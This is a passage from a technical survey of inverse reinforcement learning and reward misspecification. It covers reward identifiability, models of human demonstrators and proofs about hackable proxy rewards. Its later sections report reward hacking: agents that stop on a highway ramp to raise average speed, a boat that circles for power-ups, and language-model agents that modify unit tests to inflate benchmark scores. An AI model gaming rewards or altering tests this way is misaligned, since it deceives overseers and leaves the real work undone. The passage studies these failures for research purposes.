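Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two such demonstrators with different discount factors or environments are enough to find the reward up to a constant, provided no non-constant choice of values could account for the behaviour of both. Nobody can set a person's discount factor, so in practice the designer would change the environment. A demonstration with the jammed door would help, because a person who wants to reach G wouldn't keep trying the door.

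*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a calculation that a designer can do if the transition probabilities are known. It gives a weaker condition under which a reward that fits two demonstrators leads to the best policy in a particular third environment. It also shows that the reward can remain ambiguous if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does.

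These results assume exact knowledge of how the demonstrators behave. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly they can fail with finite data. Its example has two states, and the true reward is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. One demonstrator acts in an environment where actions have no effect on the next state, and the other acts in an environment where they have a tiny effect. That tiny effect is enough to satisfy the condition, but both demonstrators act almost at random, so the true reward multiplied by −1 explains their behavior nearly as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where actions matter, optimizing the negated reward leads the agent away from the second state.

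A yes-or-no condition is therefore not enough, and they measure how different the two environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that it can't detect. Both sets contain the constants, and an angle $\theta$ measures how far apart they are otherwise. If the recovered reward explains both demonstrators to within an error $\hat\varepsilon$, then the regret in any new environment is at most

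$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $C$ depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes this bound about four times as large.

For the usual maximum entropy model, $1/C$ can be enormous. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of its factors alone is $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. The bound covers the worst case, and results in a small gridworld were more encouraging. The researchers recovered rewards from two demonstrators who faced winds from different directions, then tested the rewards with a third wind direction and with the actions rearranged. The rewards transferred better when stronger wind made the two demonstrators' environments more different.

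Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward recovered from a single demonstrator works in environments close enough to the original, so a reward for driving may still work when the car's tyres are slightly worn.

Some environments yield far more informative demonstrations than others, so it helps if a designer can choose where to collect them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that requests each new demonstration in whichever available environment should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In a test with 100 mazes, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to reach the performance that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach, because a demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other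 cells are equally good.

They also prove that more demonstrations reduce only part of the regret in a new environment. That part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones, and only a different collection of environments can reduce it.

A designer with demonstrations from one environment has to choose among the rewards that fit them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that many methods in effect pick one arbitrarily, while others look for the policy that does least badly over all of them. It proposes using an average of the rewards instead. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) warns that working with the complete set of fitting rewards is practical only when there are few states and actions.

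### Where no demonstration went

The discussion so far assumes that the demonstrator visits every state that matters. In theory, a noisy demonstrator eventually does, because they take every action with some probability. In practice, demonstrations rarely include the states that a designer worries about most. If crashing lowers the return by 20, the Bayesian model predicts that a driver chooses it about once for every 485 million times they choose the safe action, and no collection of recorded trips is that large.

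Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour leaves the reward almost unconstrained in states the demonstrator never visits. The only restriction is that going there must not become attractive. Suppose a careful driver earns 1 per step on the road, which is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. A recovered reward could give −200 for driving onto the pavement and then 10 for every step spent there. Leaving the road would return −200 + 0.9 × 100 = −110, so this reward fully explains why the driver never does it. But if the car skidded onto the pavement, an agent maximizing this reward would stay there, because staying is worth 100.

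In places the demonstrations don't cover, the reward depends on its form. A weighted sum of features applies the same weights everywhere, so a penalty for being close to pedestrians still applies on the pavement, but this helps only if the features describe what matters there. If the reward is a neural network, AIRL also trains it in places that the half-trained policy visits. Elsewhere, its output depends on how the network happens to generalise. A new agent that explores differently may soon reach places where the network wasn't trained, and if the reward there is too high by accident, the agent will learn to go back.

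Preference labels can in principle fill both kinds of gap, since people can judge a clip of something that no careful driver would demonstrate. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of clips of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, provided people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the door example, someone could compare the step from L to G with the step from S to L. They would prefer the first with probability 0.73 under the true reward and 0.0002 under the shaped reward. Comparing complete runs from S wouldn't distinguish the two rewards, because the shaping cancels out just as it does in demonstrations.

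### Training a new agent on the recovered reward

The most direct test of a recovered reward is to freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, did this with 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide and recovered several rewards from the ships' movements. Then they trained new agents on each reward and counted how often these reached their destination. They also measured how well each reward predicted the moves of ships it had not seen, where a score closer to 0 is better:

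| Recovered reward | Prediction score | New agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Neural network, state and action | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| Neural network with a setting for each ship | −1.29 | 35.0% |
| State-only AIRL | −1.43 | 80.9% |

Agents that moved at random arrived 8.9% of the time. For agents trained on the weighted sum, the success rate rose to 38.5%, then fell as they learned to loiter in high-reward areas. Yet the same reward produced the most realistic routes when the researchers planned them with the method they had used to fit it. Training on the reward with the best predictions was also unreliable, with large differences between its three runs. How well a reward predicts a ship's next move is evidently a poor guide to how agents will behave when they optimise it.

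In one experiment, new agents trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator reached their goals 61.7% of the time, which suggests that GAIL can leave a reusable reward. The argument that it leaves none assumes a policy that matches the demonstrations perfectly, which is rare in practice. But reaching the destination is only a partial measure of success, because all these agents sailed in the waters the demonstrations came from and the researchers had no true reward to compare with.

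Villin and colleagues changed the environment and did know the true reward. They created random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, collected 100 demonstrations for each method, and computed the best policy for the recovered reward in 1,000 unseen environments. The numbers below are the largest regret, multiplied by 100, for two ways of generating the ten training environments:

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
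|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the demonstrator, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With demonstrations from one environment, IRL did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. This undercuts the common argument for IRL that a reward carries over to new situations better than a copied policy. The rewards could depend on the action, so they were open to the same kind of error as in the door example. With demonstrations from several environments that varied evenly, IRL did better than copying. When the environments varied unevenly, using each in turn made IRL only slightly better than copying, and the algorithm's choice of environments mattered much more.

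In larger simulated robots, too, how well a recovered reward works depends on what changes. In *ConTraIRL* (2026), an earlier method called TraIRL and the paper's own method performed about equally well when only the dynamics changed. When the test used new combinations of dynamics and goals, TraIRL's rewards led to 50% to 57% of the demonstrator's return on average, compared with 93% to 97% for the new method, which learns about dynamics and goals separately. Many evaluations are less demanding. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trained policies on its recovered rewards for a maze and a kitchen robot, with competitive results. For two harder tasks, it tested only whether the reward distinguished good recordings from bad ones. A reward can pass that test and still be too high in situations none of the recordings show.

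*IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructed the reward behind a language model that had been trained on a known reward. Retraining the same starting model on the reconstruction recovered 96% to 99% of the original improvement. For one of the known rewards, GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the original trained model's 48.5% of the time, close to an even split. This is a favourable case, because the demonstrator was trained with reinforcement learning and the new model started from the same point.

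How long the new agent trains can matter as well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents on rewards corrected with preference labels, rather than on rewards from IRL. The new agents did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, blood sugar control and a pandemic. But in the blood sugar task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during reward correction. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as the original.

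## What if the demonstrator does not choose as the method assumes?

In IRL, the designer has to supply a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Even a correct model leaves several rewards possible, as the door example showed. If the model is wrong, the algorithm may infer with high confidence a reward that the demonstrator doesn't have.

Most methods assume that the demonstrator is optimal, is noisily rational as in Bayesian IRL (or "Boltzmann-rational", with rationality parameter $k$), or follows the maximum causal entropy model. In all three models, the demonstrator knows how the environment works, discounts later rewards at a constant rate, and makes mistakes only at random, if at all.

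People's mistakes follow patterns. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributes the missed deadline to a bias toward short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. Other people lack skill. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), ten people played Lunar Lander and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. Others act from habit, like a commuter who takes a route only because they took it yesterday.

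Short-sightedness can make people with the same preferences look as if they have different ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people who discount the near future especially steeply. A naive person of this kind takes a route past a donut shop without foreseeing that she will want to stop once she is close. A sophisticated person foresees this and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality could infer that the first person loves donuts and the second dislikes the shorter route.

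### The road that wasn't closed

False beliefs do similar damage. Suppose a commuter would be better off by 1 on route B than on route A, and both routes are open. The commuter has heard a false rumour, though, and thinks B is closed with probability 0.9. Turning back at a closed road would make the trip worse than route A by 4. Relative to A, the commuter therefore expects B to be worth

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

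With $k = 1$, the commuter takes A on about 97% of days. This assumes that the rare trips by B don't change the commuter's belief. An algorithm that assumes the commuter knows the road is open will fit the same 97% with a reward that makes B worse than A by 3.5. More data will make the algorithm more certain of this wrong reward, and an agent trained on that reward will avoid the better road.

A designer can include the false belief in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* represents beliefs as probabilities of different states, so the algorithm can allow for what the person thought was true. If the commuter gave the rumour a probability of 0.9, and $x$ is the advantage of route B when it is open, then $0.1x - 3.6 = -3.5$, which gives the correct answer, $x = 1$. But the designer has to know how strongly the commuter believed the rumour. Assuming a probability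 of 0.8 gives $x = -1.5$, so the commuter again appears to dislike B, while assuming 0.95 gives $x = 6$.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

It would be convenient if an algorithm could work out the person's beliefs and biases from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do so without further assumptions. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including every bias and false belief. Their argument goes like this:

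1. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ together produce a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees at most $\pi$.
2. Every reward fits every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ regardless.
3. The observer therefore needs a reason to prefer some pairs to others. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, which favours the pair that the shortest computer program can describe.
4. Any pair that fits can generate $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But a few lines of code turn $\pi$ into a pair that fits and is useless, so useless pairs are among the simplest.
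5. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner minimise where it used to maximise, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.
6. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the useless ones, since it has to specify human biases in detail.

All of the following pairs explain a commuter who takes route A every day:

| Planner | Reward |
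|---|---|
| Takes A whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for A, 0 for B |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for A, 0 for B |
| Plans well but believes B is closed | B is better when open |
| Plans as badly as possible, with the same belief | The previous reward with every sign reversed |

The sixth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting, for example, that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that even one person's view varies from one occasion to another. The fourth and fifth steps also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which short programs can express operations such as reversing a sign. Occam's razor still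 fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

The fifth step is damaging even if the conjecture is false, because an agent that optimises the reversed reward does what the person least wants. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour in every environment. It can, however, resolve much of the ambiguity that remains under a correct model.

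Ordinary IRL avoids this problem by assuming a particular planner in advance. The argument is a serious objection only to learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour with no assumption except a preference for simpler explanations.

### Assumptions and extra data

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn by watching behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. A weak normative assumption may be enough to exclude the worst pairs of planner and reward function. For instance, assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want rules out the planner that always minimises reward.

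Evidence about how a demonstrator reaches a decision can also help show what it wants. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and believe her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he will win. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still need to know what the program's variables meant, and the equivalent is much harder to find out for a brain.

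Shah and colleagues tested two practical assumptions in simulation. They created six demonstrators, one optimal and five biased, and a noisy version of each, for twelve in total. Of the five biased demonstrators, three were short-sighted in different ways, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each of the twelve acted in thousands of random 14 × 14 gridworlds in which seven cells had a reward.

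One method learned the planner from 7,000 gridworlds where the reward was known, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second knew no rewards. It started with a neural network trained to imitate an optimal planner and adjusted network and rewards together. The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results by type of demonstrator gives:

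| Planner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, started as optimal, then adjusted | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, assumed near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

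Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the inaccuracy of neural-network planners outweighs this benefit, because exact calculation recovered 98.1% for the optimal demonstrator. Exact calculation also did better for all five biased demonstrators without noise. But it did very badly with several of the noisy demonstrators, so their averages don't support the conclusion across all demonstrators.

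The network with no starting assumption is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in rearranged gridworlds better than the network that started as an optimal planner (72.4% against 63.6%), yet its rewards were almost useless. Its score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the planner had learned the behaviour and the rewards had hardly changed.

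The method with known rewards depends on the person planning in the same way in both sets of tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns how people behave from examples, and likewise assumes that the examples come from the same kind of demonstrator. Shah and colleagues, who used no human data, note that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

A known bias can even help a learner infer the reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beside a hole. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are, so their behavior doesn't show which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals the person's preference.

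### Which errors are harmless?

A designer who can't learn the planner needs to know how wrong the assumed one may be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer for unlimited data. Suppose the demonstrator follows a rule $g$ and the algorithm assumes a rule $f$. The algorithm then finds a reward $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$. An error is harmless if every such $\hat r$ has the same best policies as the true reward $r^*$, or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order:

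| Assumed model | Errors that keep the best policies | Errors that keep the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong value of $k$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Noisy rationality is a fairly weak assumption for someone who needs only the best policy, but it still requires the demonstrator to choose the better option most often. The commuter who believed the rumour took the worse road most often, so they don't meet this condition.

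A wrong $k$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues add a related result for their method of choosing environments. It applies when the demonstrator's behaviour fits a single nearby reward in every environment. If only $k$ is wrong, the demonstrator's shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors cause little shortfall. A false rumour about one road is different, because there may be no single nearby reward that also explains what the commuter does elsewhere.

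None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even slightly wrong values may not give roughly the right policies, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that they would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, there is some true reward for which the recovered one can be about 0.5 away.

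Suppose, for example, that a person can pay 905 now to receive 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later payment is worth 900, so accepting would lose 5 and the person nearly always declines. The algorithm is given the 1,000 but has to infer the cost, and it assumes a discount factor of 0.89. At that factor, the later payment is worth 890, so the algorithm infers a cost of 895 to explain the same reluctance. If the designer trains an agent on this reward with the correct factor of 0.9, accepting appears to gain 5, so the agent accepts every time and loses 5 each time.

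If the assumed discount factor were 0.899, the amounts would have to be about ten times larger to cause the same loss. The theorem covers every possible reward, including those with enormous amounts that nearly cancel out. A designer who can rule out such rewards may get a better guarantee, if the true reward isn't one of them. Still, estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 is optimistic.

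The 2024 paper also proves that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward. Someone who takes route A on 50.1% of days appears to prefer it by 0.004, and someone who takes it on 49.9% appears to prefer B by as much. The distance between these two rewards is 1, the maximum, because the scale ignores how strong a preference is. Getting the preference backwards would make almost no difference on this commute, but it could matter much more in a new environment where the same preference has larger consequences.

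### How likely is the worst case?

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they begin with a similar negative result. For tasks with continuous actions, they prove that a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the algorithm to a very wrong reward. For example, suppose that people choose a number between 0 and 1, and that some prefer low numbers and others high ones. Those with the strongest preference for low numbers are also a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number within a trillionth of 0.9. They do this only about once in a thousand choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But if the only recorded choice is 0.9, the algorithm infers a preference for high numbers, even though the choice was far more likely made by someone with the strongest preference for low ones.

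Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases. Their main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person switch from chocolate to vanilla. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward's parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average difference between the person's action probabilities and the model's, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. Then

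$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving $D$ halves the bound, so a better model of the person gives a better guarantee.

They also bound $D$ for short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about the environment. These bounds can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound on $D$ is about 7.3. Even a model that chooses among the four actions at random differs by only 1.39 from a person who always picks the same one.

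The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In gridworlds and Lunar Lander, with simulated biases, small errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. In a test with ten real Lunar Lander players, the researchers trained a policy to imitate them and moved the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards this policy. The reward error fell as the model improved.

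Each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward. Skalse and Abate point out that this is rarely true, and they object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two small rewards with opposite signs can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

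The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate's theorems cover all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues add conditions that exclude the worst ones. A designer who infers a few weights for well-understood features is probably closer to the setting of Hong and colleagues' experiments. A large neural network can represent many more of the rewards that cause trouble in the theorems.

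Recent work still has to deal with wrong models of the demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal and works with a set of feasible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates two problems that are easy to confuse. A neural network may be unable to represent the right answer, or the person may not choose as the model assumes. If the person doesn't choose as assumed, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the person's own.

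### Errors in the formula and errors in the model of the person

This makes a recovered reward harder to check than a written one. If a designer sets the crash penalty too low, the mistake is in the formula, where a colleague can find it with simple arithmetic. The mistake about the commuter is in the IRL algorithm's assumption about how people choose, which a designer using someone else's software may never examine. The recovered reward makes route B worse by 3.5, which looks like an ordinary preference and predicts the commuter's trips perfectly. To find the error, the designer would have to ask the commuter why they avoid B, or see which route they take once they know the road is open.

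The same commuter could have written a good reward for this task. The negative of the travel time in minutes would probably work, and the rumour wouldn't affect it, because a belief about whether a road is open isn't part of what the commuter wants. In Hungry Thirsty, demonstrations would probably work better than written rewards. Many of the experts wrote rewards that failed, but they could presumably have steered the agent between the food and the water themselves with little trouble.

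## How wrong can a prior reward be before optimising it does harm?

The algorithm that optimises a prior reward has no information about where the reward came from. An engineer's formula and a network fitted to demonstrations both assign numbers to situations, and training searches for behaviour that increases their total. How much harm this does depends on where the function differs from the true reward and on how well the learner searches.

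### Almost any error leaves room for harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a very strict standard. They call two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $R_1$ is the proxy reward and $R_2$ the true reward, a learner that switches from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ could raise its proxy return while lowering its true return. The rewards are unhackable if this cannot happen for any pair of policies.

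In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy of [1, 1, 0] omits only the kitchen and is unhackable because it never ranks one room above two. Equal weights are also a safe proxy when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], but not when it is [1, 1.5, 3], because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

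These results assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can also act at random, the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward become a hackable pair. Under the proxy, a policy that always cleans just the attic scores 1, while a policy that cleans the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.8 and otherwise does nothing scores 0.8. Their true returns are 1 and 1.6, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

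Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on visit counts, which are the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards. If each policy is a point with its visit counts as coordinates, then each reward has one direction in which the return rises fastest. Let $u$ and $v$ be these directions for $R_1$ and $R_2$, as arrows of length 1 within the space of counts that the environment allows. Now take a small step in the direction $u - v$. The two returns change in proportion to

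$$u\cdot(u-v) = 1 - u\cdot v \qquad\text{and}\qquad v\cdot(u-v) = u\cdot v - 1$$

The first is positive and the second is negative unless $u = v$, in which case the rewards rank all policies identically. The stochastic policies fill a region of nonzero volume, so a small enough step from some starting point always leads to another policy.

Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these sets have volume too. A finite set of policies does allow useful unhackable pairs of reward functions, but most learners try many random policies during training.

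Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned by methods such as IRL may be better as "auxiliaries to policy learning" than as specifications. They recommend using such a reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This is close to using the reward only as early guidance, which is the weakest use of a prior reward.

They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It ignores how much true return is lost, so a weight of 1.01 instead of 1 can make a pair of reward functions hackable. It also counts policies that no learner would find. In their example, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, even if its owner would prefer that. Hackability shows that harm is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

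### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to Covid, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards with three kinds of error. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others replaced one quantity with another, such as commute time with average speed. One measured the right quantity over too small an area, by monitoring speed only near a merge.

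They trained policy networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at some network size.

One of the sudden drops occurred where a ramp joins a highway. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 22 m/s, the average speed is 22 m/s. If the car on the ramp stays put and the others drive at 25 m/s, the average is 500/21, or about 23.8 m/s. The proxy, average speed, is higher even though the car on the ramp never reaches its destination.

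A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this. Training length also mattered. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. Pan and colleagues still list this proxy as harmless, presumably because the list is based only on network size.

Some errors were harmless. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score.

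Skalse and colleagues cite a boat-racing game from 2016 as an example of reward hacking. The boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

Agents can exploit rewards for programming too, because designers often score code with unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results. It cites *ImpossibleBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how readily language models exploit test cases. A reward that counts passed tests is as high for an altered test as for working code. But a benchmark measures what finished models do, so we can't tell from it how much of this behaviour they learned from faulty rewards in training.

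### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Under the strict definition, a sensible guess and a random formula are usually both hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, distinguish the two using a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer already has. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

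This definition covers both written and learned rewards. Someone who writes a reward usually imagines typical behaviour and picks a quantity that correlates with success there, such as average speed in ordinary traffic. A learned reward should correlate with the true one on the kind of behaviour it was fitted to, if it generalises well there. Optimisation breaks the correlation by moving the agent to situations that the base policy hardly ever visits. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so typical traffic doesn't show that a higher average speed can come with a longer commute time.

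Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Let $r$ be the correlation under the base policy $\pi_0$, $\tilde R$ the proxy and $R$ the true reward. $J$ is now a discounted average reward per step, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi) - J_{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

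The left side is the gain in true reward. The right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy and the base policy divide their time. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped on a ramp and the new policy spends 50%. If the two are otherwise alike, $\chi^2$ is about 24. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, $\chi^2$ is about 2,500. If the base policy never stops there, the theorem doesn't apply.

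If the correlation is 0.8, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6. A policy with $\chi^2 = 0.25$ that raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations must then raise the true reward by at least $(0.4 - 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. A policy that optimises the proxy further might raise it by 1.0 standard deviations but have a $\chi^2$ of 4. The bound is then $(1.0 - 1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so the true reward may still have risen, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

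This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward fitted to preference labels, developers usually penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues see two weaknesses in this penalty. First, KL divergence grows slowly as situations become rarer. For the time spent on the ramp, it is 1.6 in the first case and only 3.9 in the second. Second, small changes in action can add up. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action, but eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far out of the healthy range.

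They tested both penalties in five environments. Three were adapted from Pan and colleagues, one was RLHF, and the last was a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. Here are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Covid | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
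| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy in every environment. Adding the $\chi^2$ penalty produced a better one every time, though for Covid it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. In RLHF, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

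The results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each penalty is shown at the best of several strengths, and finding the best one requires knowing the true reward. The formula for the right strength uses $r$, which also depends on the true reward, but a designer could estimate $r$ by asking people to score a sample of situations from the base policy.

The definition also suits written rewards better than recovered ones, because it compares rewards one step at a time. In the door example, the demonstrator's three possible steps earn 1, 0 and 1 under the true reward, and 1, 4.5 and −4 under the shaped one. These values are negatively correlated, so the shaped reward wouldn't count as a proxy, even though both rewards give every policy the same return while the door works.

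### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues consider an agent so capable that it knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. It scores only outcomes (complete records of what happens), not the agent's actions directly, which is what they mean by "consequentialist".

They define catastrophe using two reference levels. The upper level is the highest true reward one can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network is at about this level, since it falls over and lies there. The lower level is the highest true reward one can expect from an agent that expertly optimises a reward unrelated to the true one. They expect this level to be far below the fallen robot's, because such an agent would rearrange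 the world to suit an arbitrary formula. Performance is catastrophic if it is below a threshold $V$ between these levels.

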